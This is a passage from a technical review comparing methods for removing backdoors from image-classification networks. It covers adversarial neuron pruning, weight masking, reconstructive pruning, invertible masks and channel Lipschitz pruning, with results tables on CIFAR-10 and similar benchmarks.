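| BadNets | 99.97 | 11.70 | 2.95 | 5.34 | 0.45 |
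| Blended | 100.00 | 47.17 | 10.20 | 65.39 | 0.46 |
| Input-aware, all-to-one | 98.49 | 0.99 | 1.70 | 20.73 | 0.88 |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 92.88 | 1.36 | 1.83 | 32.36 | 0.86 |
| Label-consistent | 99.94 | 12.51 | 1.17 | 3.40 | 3.98 |
| SIG | 94.26 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Accuracy loss (points) | – | 3.53 | 7.04 | 2.00 | 1.47 |

ANP reduced attack success to below 1% for five of the six attacks. The exception was the label-consistent attack, where ANP's results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.83 points, and fine-tuning at the higher learning rate gave lower and more consistent attack success. Fine-tuning at that rate came close to ANP on most attacks, but it lowered accuracy by 7.04 points, and its attack success on Blended varied widely, averaging 10.20% with a standard deviation of 20.64 points.

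ANP lowered accuracy by 1.47 points on average, but by 3.53 points for BadNets, from 93.73% to 90.20%, and by 0.24 to 1.38 points for the other attacks. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy on the BadNets network by only 1.55 points. Wu and Wang report a spread for every repaired network but none for the networks before repair, so the five runs seem to repeat the repair on one backdoored network per attack. These runs show how much ANP's results vary on a given network but give little evidence of how much its success depends on the network.

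With 5,000 clean images, fine-pruning reduced attack success to 2.2% on average and ANP reduced it to 1.9%. But fine-pruning's average accuracy loss rose to 7.2 points, while ANP's fell to 0.5. Oddly, fine-pruning did more harm with ten times as much clean data, as did fine-tuning at the lower learning rate. Wu and Wang suspect that a network quickly memorises a small set of images and then stops changing, which leaves its old features mostly intact. Alternatively, the learning rates may not have suited the larger set, in which case the comparison overstates ANP's advantage.

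A later test supports the second possibility. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave each method 5% of the training data and several candidate settings or stopping points, then kept each method's most accurate network among those with attack success of at most 10%. On a BadNets network for CIFAR-10, fine-tuning left 3.00% attack success and lost 0.56 points of accuracy, fine-pruning left 2.23% and lost no accuracy, and ANP left 5.07% and lost 1.20 points. Against the input-aware attack, fine-tuning never got below 10%, fine-pruning left 7.37% and ANP left 2.93%.

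No real defender could select networks this way, but the selection helped all the methods. ANP's advantage therefore seems largest when clean images are scarce or the trigger varies from image to image. With a plain patch trigger and a few thousand clean images, well-chosen fine-tuning may be enough.

### Where the lost accuracy goes

Song and colleagues also measured accuracy for each class and found that the accuracy lost after ANP was often concentrated in the target class. In the BadNets case on CIFAR-10, overall accuracy fell by 1.20 points, while target-class accuracy fell by 15.53. With ten classes, that drop alone would lower overall accuracy by 1.55 points, so the other nine classes must have gained slightly on average. On CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, overall accuracy fell by 1.91 points and target-class accuracy by 52. After ANP repaired a WaNet network on CIFAR-100,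 overall accuracy rose by 2.20 points, but target-class accuracy fell by 16.67.

Neurons that push images towards "airplane" presumably also help the network recognise real airplanes, so removing them affects both. Some of the fall in attack success may then occur because the network predicts the target label less often in general, and only some because it no longer responds to the trigger. But ANP did not reduce accuracy on the target class under any of the three attacks that Song and colleagues tried on a set of German traffic signs, and the drop was one point under the input-aware attack on CIFAR-100. Still, a defender who checks only overall accuracy can miss a badly damaged class, especially when there are many classes.

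### Training the masks without the perturbation

ANP could work for a reason unrelated to sensitivity. Any method that learns masks on clean images might give backdoor neurons low values, since they aren't needed to classify those images. Wu and Wang tested this on the BadNets network by setting α to 1, which removes the perturbed term and leaves ordinary mask training.

Without the perturbation, attack success stayed high throughout the optimisation, and no mask came close to zero. With it, attack success fell sharply and a distinct group of masks went to zero. This would be expected from the toy neuron. A dormant neuron has no effect on the clean loss, so nothing drives its mask down unless there is a perturbation.

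When Wu and Wang removed neurons in order of their masks, lowest first, attack success became low once about 5% were gone, whether the masks came from ordinary training or ANP. Beyond 5%, the network with ordinary masks began to lose accuracy quickly, while ANP's network stayed accurate. So even without the perturbation, backdoor neurons had slightly lower masks than most, but useful neurons were mixed in with them. The adversarial step separates the two groups and creates a visible gap between low and high masks, which a defender needs in order to decide where to stop pruning.

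Much of this separation happens early. After only 20 rounds, removing the 4% of neurons with the lowest masks cut attack success to 6.28%, although accuracy was down to 86.65%. Removing more than 10% made attack success rise again, which suggests the ranking was still unreliable. After 100 rounds, the results were close to those after 2,000, as long as Wu and Wang removed fewer than 8% of neurons.

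After a longer training run of 2,000 rounds, the researchers had to remove about one percentage point more of the neurons to disable the backdoor. They suspect that sensitive neurons unrelated to the backdoor receive low masks late in training and are therefore pruned before some backdoor neurons.

### How much the settings matter

On the BadNets network, attack success stayed below 4% for any α up to 0.6, and accuracy stayed at 90% or above for any α from 0.1 upwards. Blended and the label-consistent attack gave similar results, with attack success rising once α exceeded about 0.5. Wu and Wang therefore suggest that a defender who doesn't know the attack can tune α on a known one such as BadNets. The defender would need a second backdoored network for this, but the similar results across the three attacks make the advice plausible.

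The paper reports that perturbation budgets from 0.2 to 0.7 worked, again on the BadNets network. At 0.2, the attack success rate after ANP was 7.45%. Accuracy fell at very large budgets, and the paper's explanation is that the mask optimization did not converge to a good solution, so ANP also removed useful neurons.

The toy neuron suggests why a small perturbation budget can fail. At ε = 0.1, a mask of 0.88 is enough to keep the neuron silent, even if the perturbation also strengthens the previous layer's signal by 10%. Lowering the mask further does not improve the objective, and at 0.88 the neuron is not pruned in the final step.

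A more thorough search can partly make up for this. Wu and Wang varied the number of perturbation steps per round on the Blended network:

| Steps | Attack success, ε = 0.1 | Accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Attack success, ε = 0.4 | Accuracy, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.19% | 93.62% | 0.46% | 93.44% |
| 2 | 13.40% | 93.07% | 1.30% | 94.07% |
| 5 | 1.06% | 92.95% | 5.30% | 93.57% |
| 10 | 0.90% | 92.72% | 31.34% | 94.28% |

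More steps helped at the small budget but did harm at the large one, where ten steps left almost a third of triggered images going to the target label. Wu and Wang explain that too many neurons become sensitive when the budget is large and the search is strong, so ANP can no longer pick out those that belong to the backdoor. Ten steps should come closer than one to the true maximum in the objective, yet the repair got worse. ANP's success at its default settings thus depends partly on only roughly approximating that maximum, and strong sensitivity alone is not a reliable mark of a backdoor neuron.

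The budget also depends on the architecture. For MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones, the masks failed to converge at 0.4, so Wu and Wang used 0.2. ResNet-50 has many layers and still worked at 0.4, so depth alone is probably not the reason. A small network may have fewer spare neurons, which would make it less able to compensate when the perturbation changes every neuron at once.

Wu and Wang call ANP insensitive to its settings, but this holds only near the conditions they tested. ANP failed on MobileNet-V2 even with the default budget, which lies well inside their working range. Later adaptations have moved much further from the original conditions. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applied ANP to models that process both images and text, using a budget of 0.012, less than a thirtieth of the original.

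### Cutting by mask value

Once the masks are ready, the defender could remove a fixed share of the neurons, such as the 5% with the lowest mask values, or all neurons with mask values below a fixed threshold. Wu and Wang compared these two rules on ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2 models backdoored with BadNets.

No single share of neurons to remove suited all four networks. ResNet-18 had to lose about 5% of its neurons before attack success became low, but MobileNet-V2 suffered a large drop in accuracy when it lost more than that. Pruning by mask value gave high accuracy and low attack success in all four networks at any threshold between 0.2 and 0.5. A threshold lets the number of removed neurons vary with the network, so the defender doesn't have to guess it in advance. Wu and Wang chose 0.2, which removes the fewest neurons of any threshold in that range.

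The overlap is good evidence that the rule carries over between architectures, but all four networks had the same attack, and the main experiments used a single dataset, CIFAR-10. Such small benchmarks are common. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that more than 73% of the defenses were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a harder benchmark.

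Not all later work has kept the threshold at 0.2. The vision-language adaptation used 0.5. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) point out in *TARE* that the benchmark suite BackdoorBench picks the threshold by attack success on test images, which a real defender couldn't do.

ANP's results also depend on which layers it is applied to. On a small MNIST network with a BadNets backdoor, Wu and Wang applied ANP only to the two convolutional layers and got 0.43% attack success with 99.04% accuracy. When they applied it only to the fully connected layer, attack success was 4.42% and accuracy was 92.48%. They suspect that the neurons most closely tied to a simple trigger are in early layers.

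*GhostWord* (2026), which tested ANP on speech recognition models, had the same problem. It kept the threshold of 0.2 and tried budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Masking only one set of fully connected layers left the backdoor intact, and masking only the other gave too little protection.

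## Two revisions: masking weights softly and unlearning clean images first

ANP works only if the perturbation search pushes the network's predictions toward the target label, which may not happen with very few clean images. Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, perturbed a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor using smaller and smaller sets of CIFAR-10 images. With a large set, the perturbed network predicted the target class much more often than any other. With ten images, its predictions were spread fairly evenly over the classes. Pruning with ten images left an attack success rate of 32.83% and a clean accuracy of only 60.35%.

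### How few images are too few?

Wu and Wang had tried ANP with 50 images and reported much better results. Average attack success ranged from 0.23% to 5.70% over their six attacks, and accuracy from 85.66% to 89.54%, which is 4 to 8 points below the unrepaired networks. No other method they tested kept attack success low on all six. The 5.70% was for Blended, where results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.87 points. The BadNets result, 0.45% with a standard deviation of 0.17, is identical to the one for 500 images, so it may be a copying error.

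Unlike Wu and Wang, Chai and Chen include images of the target class when they compute the attack success rate, so a CIFAR-10 network without a backdoor scores about 10%. They treat any rate below 15% as a successful repair.

By that standard, ANP still removed their BadNets backdoor with 50 images, but accuracy fell by 6.7 points. Wu and Wang's BadNets network lost 7.1 points, so the results are roughly similar for the one attack that appears in both tests. ANP did worse on Chai and Chen's four other attacks, two versions of Trojan and two with nearly invisible triggers, where accuracy fell by 16 to 19 points. A shortage of images can't fully explain this, because the Trojan version with a watermark trigger still succeeded 38.48% of the time even when ANP had 5,000 images.

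Chai and Chen also found that ANP damages small networks that use batch normalisation, such as a VGG network with six convolutional layers and 448 channels. In the BadNets case, ANP reduced this network's accuracy from 85.98% to 77.34% even with 5,000 images, and to 49.81% with 50 images. For one of the nearly invisible triggers, attack success after ANP was 0.15%. About a tenth of the test images belong to the target class, so a score that low means the network no longer recognised those images once they carried the trigger.

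Both weaknesses look milder on other data. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey and benchmark of repair methods, cautions that the evidence for ANP failing with fewer than 100 images comes only from CIFAR-10. Chai and Chen's own appendix supports this with results on German traffic signs, where ANP, given one image for each of the 43 classes, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by only one to two points. However, it left some backdoors in place, with attack success as high as 46.52%.

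### Soft masks and a pattern in the image

Chai and Chen's adversarial weight masking (AWM) gives every weight its own mask between 0 and 1. These soft masks are never rounded to 0 or 1, so there is no threshold to choose. Suppose a channel takes input from a patch detector with weight 2 and from a wheel detector with weight 1. ANP has to keep or remove the whole channel, but AWM can multiply the patch weight by 0.05 and leave the wheel weight unchanged.

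AWM requires choosing about 11 million masks for a ResNet-18, compared with 4,810 for ANP. Wu and Wang credited that small number for ANP's modest need for data, so AWM loses this advantage. In effect, AWM is a kind of fine-tuning in which weights can shrink but can't grow or change sign.

AWM also perturbs the images instead of the neurons. Its objective is

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^d}\ \alpha\,L(x;\,m\odot\theta)\;+\;\beta\max_{\|\Delta\|_1\le\tau}L(x+\Delta;\,m\odot\theta)\;+\;\gamma\,\|m\|_1$$

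where θ holds the network's $d$ weights, and Δ is a single pattern added to every clean image. The sum of the pattern's absolute pixel changes can't exceed τ. The last term favours small masks. In each round, AWM starts from a blank pattern, takes ten steps to make it more harmful, and then takes ten steps to adjust the masks so that the network withstands it. With the default τ of 1,000, the pattern can change about a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image heavily. The clean loss counts nine times as much as the perturbed loss, whereas ANP gives the perturbed loss more weight.

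A single pattern that causes many different images to be misclassified is hard to find in an ordinary network. A backdoored network has already learned to associate one pattern with one wrong label, so the search is likely to find the trigger or something that works like it. Chai and Chen acknowledge that the objective only rewards misclassification, so the search could also find a pattern unrelated to the backdoor. AWM thus shifts from sensitivity to parameter changes towards sensitivity to image changes, though it still judges weights by their effect on the final prediction.

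The results below, in percent, are for ResNet-18 networks repaired with ten CIFAR-10 images, one per class. Before repair, the networks had about 88% accuracy.

| Attack | Attack success, ANP | Attack success, AWM | Accuracy, ANP | Accuracy, AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 32.83 | 8.98 | 60.35 | 76.46 |
| Trojan, square | 13.88 | 10.68 | 68.32 | 78.26 |
| Trojan, watermark | 35.50 | 8.66 | 50.42 | 74.28 |
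| Invisible, few pixels changed | 22.46 | 10.18 | 63.42 | 69.94 |
| Invisible, small overall change | 76.16 | 10.64 | 67.08 | 76.60 |

With so few images, AWM brought all five to the level expected of a network without a backdoor, but it also lowered accuracy by 10 to 18 points, perhaps too much for the network to be worth using.

Chai and Chen then added the changes to ANP one at a time. Soft masks on individual weights, still combined with parameter perturbation, reduced attack success to between 10% and 20% in all six ten-image tests. So even with ten images, perturbing parameters gave some indication of where the backdoor was, provided the method could mask single weights. Replacing the parameter perturbation with an image pattern mainly improved accuracy, by a further 6 to 14 points. The penalty on large masks lowered accuracy in four of the six tests.

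### Unlearning, then recovering

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) returned to pruning whole channels but used a much stronger perturbation. Its method, reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), first trains the network to misclassify clean images. It then finds which channels must be scaled down for the network to classify them correctly again.

The unlearning stage uses 500 clean images and changes all the network's weights to raise the loss, with no limit on the size of the changes. Training stops when accuracy on those images falls to chance (10% for ten classes), which takes 5 to 15 passes through the data. Further passes make the later repair worse, perhaps because the gradients explode and the network collapses.

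The unlearned network tends to give clean images the target label, much as Wu and Wang's perturbed networks did. Li and colleagues used this to identify the target label and were right every time for ten attacks, while Neural Cleanse's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the attack. But the target was class 0 in every case and the test included no benign networks, so it can't rule out that unlearning pushes any network towards class 0.

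The recovery stage freezes the unlearned weights and gives each channel a mask that starts at 1. It adjusts the masks to lower the loss on the same 500 images. A mask can't exceed 1, so recovery can weaken a channel but can't strengthen it or change its pattern.

Suppose that, for a picture of a ship, an ordinary channel in the unlearned network adds 1 to the "ship" score and a backdoor channel adds 3 to the "airplane" score, so the network misclassifies the ship as an airplane. Scaling the backdoor channel to less than a third of its output corrects the error, while scaling down the ordinary channel makes it worse. Recovery therefore lowers the backdoor channel's mask and leaves the ordinary channel's mask at 1. RNP then removes the channels with low masks from the original network, not the unlearned one.

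This works because unlearning is fine, changing individual weights, while recovery is coarse, changing only whole channels. If recovery could change every weight, it could reverse the unlearning without turning down any channel. Li and colleagues instead say that coarse recovery forces the network to reuse dormant backdoor neurons in place of the clean features it has lost, but the ship example does not depend on such reuse. Whichever explanation is right, when they tried all four combinations of fine and coarse stages on a BadNets network, only fine unlearning followed by coarse recovery effectively erased the trigger's traces from the feature maps.

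Neither stage is enough alone. Recovery without unlearning left attack success above 90% for all five attacks tested, which matches Wu and Wang's finding that masks trained without a perturbation don't expose the backdoor. Pruning straight after unlearning reduced attack success to below 8%, but it also reduced accuracy to 41% or less.

The results are sensitive to the mask threshold. On the BadNets network, the attack still succeeded 95.50% of the time with a threshold of 0.6, but only 0.20% of the time with 0.7. A threshold of 0.8 reduced accuracy from 93.40% to 86.92%. Li and colleagues raise the threshold until accuracy has fallen by about two percentage points. They also recommend thresholds between 0.4 and 0.7, although a threshold of 0.5 left this backdoor fully intact.

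### Twelve attacks

Li and colleagues compared RNP with ANP on twelve attacks, using ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and 500 clean images. Four of the attacks have not appeared earlier in this report. FC optimises the poisoned images so that their internal features closely match those of clean images. DFST uses a change in visual style as its trigger, AWP plants the backdoor by altering the weights directly, and LIRA learns its trigger by optimisation. All figures are percentages.

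| Attack | Attack success, ANP | Attack success, RNP | Accuracy, ANP | Accuracy, RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.53 | 0.20 | 91.61 | 92.22 |
| Trojan | 1.00 | 2.23 | 92.37 | 92.56 |
| Blended | 0.50 | 0.33 | 92.31 | 92.62 |
| Label-consistent | 15.20 | 8.87 | 92.86 | 93.12 |
| SIG | 1.19 | 0.43 | 92.97 | 94.62 |
| Input-aware | 9.20 | 15.24 | 89.66 | 90.18 |
| WaNet | 13.14 | 10.98 | 92.64 | 92.83 |
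| FC | 74.75 | 1.80 | 81.97 | 90.93 |
| DFST | 10.80 | 4.61 | 90.66 | 92.78 |
| AWP | 0.67 | 1.04 | 92.64 | 94.24 |
| LIRA | 20.25 | 13.51 | 87.78 | 92.26 |
| Adap-Blend | 23.71 | 1.09 | 90.16 | 90.38 |

RNP reduced attack success more than ANP did on nine attacks. ANP did better on Trojan, the input-aware attack and AWP, but of these three, only the input-aware results differed by more than about a percentage point. RNP kept slightly higher accuracy across all the attacks.

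The averages are 14.25% for ANP and 5.03% for RNP, but 7.2% and 5.7% without FC and Adap-Blend. Li and colleagues suspect that ANP fails on FC because the attack makes backdoor features overlap with clean ones, so perturbation doesn't separate backdoor neurons from clean ones. If so, RNP's success on FC is the best sign in this comparison that unlearning reveals something ANP's bounded perturbation misses.

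ANP also did worse in Li and colleagues' tests than in Wu and Wang's, where it reduced attack success to below 4% for both the label-consistent and the input-aware attack. Both groups added the label-consistent trigger to the same share of the training data. RNP's 8.87% attack success on the label-consistent attack is lower than what Li and colleagues measured for ANP, but higher than what Wu and Wang measured.

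When Li and colleagues gave RNP 5,000 clean images instead of 500, accuracy for the input-aware and label-consistent attacks dropped from nearly 90% to below 30%. They suggest that these triggers resemble clean features, so more unlearning leads RNP to prune useful channels. Networks trained on fewer poisoned images are also harder to repair. With 500 poisoned images in the BadNets training set instead of 5,000, RNP left 5.29% attack success and 84.80% accuracy, while ANP left 75.80% attack success and 59.42% accuracy.

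### Masks that work in both directions

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* compared 16 repair methods on 288 combinations of attack, architecture, dataset and poisoning rate. In its tests, ANP consistently outperformed both revisions, AWM and RNP, and no pruning method improved on the median results of plain fine-pruning, a method from 2018.

This ranking may be unreliable. AWM's penalty grows with the number of masks, so settings that suit one architecture may not suit another. The benchmark is also built on BackdoorBench, whose method of choosing ANP's threshold may have improved ANP's results somewhat.

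The group behind the benchmark then designed a pruning method of its own. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, learn a mask that removes the backdoor channels together with an inverse mask that keeps them and removes channels needed for clean images. Each channel has two learned numbers between 0 and 1, a mask value $a$ and a selection value $s$, which give

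$$a' = h(a-\tfrac12)+s\,h(\tfrac12-a),\qquad \bar a' = h(\tfrac12-a)+s\,h(a-\tfrac12)$$

Here $h$ is a smooth switch, close to 1 for clearly positive inputs and close to 0 for clearly negative ones. If $s$ is 0 and $a$ is 0.2, the mask $a'$ is nearly 0 and the inverse $\bar a'$ is nearly 1, so only the inverse keeps the channel. If $s$ is 1, both keep it. Most channels can therefore serve both clean images and the backdoor. ANP doesn't represent this sharing because it either keeps or removes each channel.

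After setting initial masks from clean images, the method repeats two steps:

1. For each clean image, find a perturbation that changes the original network's prediction and leads the inverse-masked network to the same wrong answer. The inverse-masked network lacks the main clean channels, so the perturbation has to rely on what remains, including the backdoor.
2. Adjust the masks so that the network with the ordinary mask classifies those perturbed images as the original network classified the clean ones.

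Dunnett and colleagues reran the 288 test cases. The table shows medians in percent, with accuracy loss relative to the original accuracy. After RNP, median attack success was between 71% and 81%.

| Method | Attack success with 2 / 10 / 100 images per class | Accuracy loss with 2 / 10 / 100 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 29.5 / 6.0 / 12.4 | 3.2 / 6.2 / 0.4 |
| ANP | 51.4 / 25.2 / 16.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
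| AWM | 79.0 / 74.7 / 66.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.4 |
| Invertible masks | 5.6 / 4.7 / 4.2 | 17.3 / 9.8 / 6.5 |

AWM and ANP barely reduced accuracy in the median case but often left the backdoor working, so they probably changed the network too little. In Chai and Chen's tests, by contrast, ANP damaged the network when it had few images. Invertible masks suppressed the backdoor much more reliably but reduced accuracy, especially with two images per class. With ten images per class, fine-pruning came fairly close to invertible masks in suppressing the backdoor and lost less accuracy.

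Dunnett and colleagues also measured whether the repaired network labels triggered images correctly, since it can stop labeling them "airplane" and still get them wrong. Their score is how far accuracy on these images falls below the network's original accuracy. With 100 images per class, the median shortfall was 21.2% for invertible masks and 56.9% for ANP. So even when ANP stops the attack, an attacker may still be able to cause errors by adding the trigger.

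The method also has clear failures. On an ImageNet subset with 100 images per class, BadNets attacks still succeeded 63.0% of the time after the defence was applied. The method can also be sensitive to the weight on its penalty term. Against the input-aware attack on traffic signs, raising the weight from 10 to 15 increased attack success from 1.1% to 52.1%. When an attacker could query the repaired network and re-optimise the trigger, attack success rose above 50% in six of ten cases, which suggests that pruning often left part of the backdoor in place.

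### Do the methods find the same neurons?

None of these papers compares which neurons the different methods remove. Li and colleagues report only how many. RNP removed fewer neurons than ANP for every attack, for example 41 versus 94 for BadNets, but RNP's set could lie inside ANP's or have little in common with it.

Pruning can remove most of a backdoor at more than one place in a network. Li and colleagues restricted RNP to one of a ResNet-18's four blocks at a time. For BadNets, attack success fell from 100% to between 6.50% and 9.98%, whichever block they pruned. Accuracy was 73.37% when they pruned the first block and 93.61% when they pruned the last. The blocks have no channels in common, so two methods could both succeed without pruning any of the same neurons.

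Chai and Chen found a different pattern when they masked one layer at a time in the small VGG network. The attack success rate was 3.34% after masking the first layer and 60.19% after masking the sixth. Their attack and architecture were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that the best layer to prune depends on the case.

The perturbations are more alike in their effect on the output. Bounded changes to neurons and unrestricted unlearning both made networks give clean images the target label. The image perturbations found with the inverse mask also produced that label more often than chance in most cases. When they produced it more often, the repaired network had lower attack success. A bias in the last layer could contribute to all three effects. Testing whether the methods agree on individual channels would require running them on the same network and comparing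 their masks with each channel's trigger-activated change.

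## Channel Lipschitz pruning: a signal read from the weights alone

All the repair methods described so far need at least a few clean images, and most perturb or retrain the network to find the backdoor. Zheng and colleagues' channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) needs no images and no search. It computes one number for each channel from the network's stored parameters, then removes the channels whose number is unusually high for their layer.

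### How strongly a channel can react

The number is based on the Lipschitz constant, which measures how strongly a function can respond to a change in its input. The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. The function $3x+5$, for example, has the constant 3. The 5 drops out because it is the same in both outputs, and a neuron's bias drops out for the same reason.

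The channel Lipschitz constant limits how far one channel's feature map can move relative to a change in the image. If the constant is 2 and a trigger moves an image by a distance of 5, the feature map can move by at most 10. A channel that reacts strongly to a small trigger must therefore have a large constant. But a large constant doesn't prove that a channel reacts to a trigger, because it may come from a change to the image that no attacker uses.

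The exact constant is impractical to compute for a deep network, so Zheng and colleagues derive an upper bound layer by layer. A layer's weight matrix $W$ can increase the distance between two inputs by at most its spectral norm $\sigma(W)$, the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector. Replacing negative values with zero never moves two values further apart. Two images that start a distance $d$ apart are therefore at most $\sigma(W^{(1)})\,d$ apart after the first layer, at most $\sigma(W^{(2)})\,\sigma(W^{(1)})\,d$ apart after the second, and so on. Channel $k$ of layer $l$ then applies its own weights $w_k$, which add a factor of at most $\|w_k\|$. This gives the channel Lipschitz bound:

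$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}}\le\|w_k^{(l)}\|\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)})$$

If the first two layers have spectral norms of 2 and 5, a third-layer channel with norm 3 has a bound of 30, and another channel in that layer with norm 1 has a bound of 10. Both bounds include the product of the earlier norms, 10, because every channel in a layer receives the same input. Dividing by this shared factor changes neither the ranking nor the ratios, so CLP omits it and compares the channels' own norms.

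The derivation assumes a plain chain of layers, whereas a ResNet-18 also has shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. The shared factor still cancels, because shortcuts alter how much change can reach a layer equally for all the channels in that layer. Comparisons between layers no longer work without the product, but CLP doesn't make any.

### From a filter to a small matrix

The formula treats a channel as a row of weights, but a convolutional channel applies its filter at every position of the input. The matrix for this operation needs a shifted copy of the filter for each position. A 3×3 filter applied to 64 feature maps of 32×32 cells has 576 weights, and its matrix has more than 67 million entries.

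CLP instead reshapes the filter into a matrix with one row per input channel and one column per filter position, here 64×9, and takes the matrix's largest singular value, or spectral norm. Zheng and colleagues describe this as an approximation that gave acceptable results.

With this approximation, the score is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. For example, with a single input channel, a 3×3 filter with a 3 in the centre and zeros elsewhere has the same score as a filter of nine ones, because both reshape to a row with Euclidean norm 3. The first filter triples any change in the image. The second adds up nine neighbouring pixels, so brightening the whole image by 1 raises its output by 9, except at the edges. In general, the true norm of a 3×3 filter lies between its score and three times its score. Two channels in the same layer can therefore have equal scores even though one is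 up to three times as sensitive as the other.

The score also includes batch normalisation. CLP merges each filter with its learned scale γ and stored standard deviation $s$ into one set of weights:

$$w_k'=\frac{\gamma_k}{s_k}\,w_k$$

The merged weights don't depend on the overall size of the raw filter weights, which normalisation cancels anyway.

Because $s$ is computed from the training images, the score depends partly on those images, including any poisoned ones. Suppose one filter outputs 1 on triggered images and 0 on all others, while a second outputs 1 on half of the clean and poisoned images and 0 on the rest. If 10% of the training images carry the trigger, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5. With γ = 1, merging multiplies the first filter's weights by 3.3 and the second's by 2, so if their raw weights are equal in size, the filter that responds to the rarer feature gets the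 higher score. This may partly explain why CLP works, but it would also raise the scores of channels that detect rare but harmless features.

### Where the cut falls

CLP handles each layer separately, in a single pass:

1. Merge each filter with its batch normalisation.
2. Reshape the result and compute its largest singular value $\sigma_k$.
3. Compute the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $d$ of these values over the layer's $K$ channels.
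4. Set the weights of every channel with $\sigma_k>m+u\,d$ to zero.

The multiplier $u$ is the only setting. Zheng and colleagues use 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, and note that this kind of cutoff is a common way to mark outliers in a normal distribution. About one value in 740 in a normal distribution is more than three standard deviations above the mean, but the norms in a layer need not be normally distributed.

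If 62 of a layer's 64 channels have norm 1 and the other two have norm 3, the mean is 1.06 and the standard deviation is 0.35. The cut at $u=3$ is then about 2.11, so CLP removes both large channels. If eight channels have norm 3 instead of two, the mean rises to 1.25 and the standard deviation to 0.66, which moves the cut to about 3.23. CLP then removes nothing, although the large channels have the same norm as before.

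CLP still wouldn't prune the eight channels if they were larger. If each had a norm of 300 instead of 3, the cut would be at 335. There are enough large channels to raise the mean and standard deviation that set the cut, so they stay below it.

Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives the exact limit. Pick a channel at random and let $Y$ be the number of standard deviations by which its norm exceeds the layer's mean. $Y$ has mean 0 and variance 1, so $(Y+t)^2$ averages $1+t^2$ for any number $t$. When $t$ is positive, every channel with $Y\ge u$ also has $(Y+t)^2\ge(u+t)^2$. The share of such channels therefore can't be larger than $(1+t^2)/(u+t)^2$, or the average would be too high. The choice $t=1/u$ gives the tightest limit:

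$$\Pr[Y\ge u]\le\frac{1}{1+u^2}$$

CLP can thus remove at most 10% of a layer at $u=3$ and 3.8% at $u=5$, whatever the weights are. A 64-channel layer can lose at most six channels at $u=3$ and two at $u=5$. In a whole ResNet-18, CLP can remove at most 470 of 4,800 channels at $u=3$ and 170 at $u=5$, after rounding down the limit for each layer.

The limit keeps CLP from pruning most of a layer, but it also keeps CLP from removing a backdoor that occupies enough channels. At $u=3$, CLP cannot remove a backdoor spread evenly over an eighth of a layer's channels, as in the example with eight large channels, however large their norms are.

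A few channels with very large norms can also raise the cut so far that CLP misses the backdoor channels. Suppose that 60 of 64 channels have norm 1, two backdoor channels have norm 3, and two harmless channels have norm 10. The cut at $u=3$ is then 6.1, so CLP removes the harmless channels and keeps the backdoor channels. A second pass over the remaining 62 channels would remove the backdoor channels, but the published algorithm makes only one pass.

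### Does the score follow the trigger?

To check whether high channel Lipschitz bounds identify backdoor channels, Zheng and colleagues compared each channel's bound with its trigger-activated change, which measures how far the channel's feature map moves when the trigger is added. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an all-to-one BadNets backdoor and made a scatter plot for each layer. In some layers, a few channels had a far larger trigger-activated change than the rest, and most of these also had abnormally high bounds. Zheng and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient, and the plots cover only one network and one attack.

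In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison for ten attacks on CIFAR-10. Also judging from scatter plots, they found that the size of each neuron's weights was highly correlated with its trigger-activated change. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, however, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) argue that the scores behind CLP and other pruning methods often agree poorly with the trigger-activated change. When they retested CLP on CIFAR-10, it left an average attack success rate of 29.33%.

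Some correlation would exist even without a backdoor. Doubling a filter's weights doubles both its norm and the change in its output when the trigger is added. Channels with larger weights therefore tend to react more to any change in the image, including a harmless one. Making the same plot for a benign network, with the same patch added to its images, would show how much of the correlation is due to the backdoor.

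The correlation also covers all the channels in a layer, while CLP prunes only the few with the highest scores. A layer with a weak correlation can still have its backdoor channels at the top, and a layer with a strong correlation can have the channel most responsive to the trigger just below the pruning threshold. Pruning the network and measuring the attack success rate is therefore a more direct test.

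### Repairing networks without images

Zheng and colleagues tested CLP on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and for Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class benchmark. The attacks poisoned 10% of the training images by default. Before pruning, average attack success was 98.72% on CIFAR-10 and 97.47% on Tiny ImageNet. The table shows attack success (%) and the loss of clean accuracy (percentage points) after pruning.

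| Attack | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy loss, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, Tiny ImageNet | Accuracy loss, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 1.38 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 1.06 | 0.91 | – | – |
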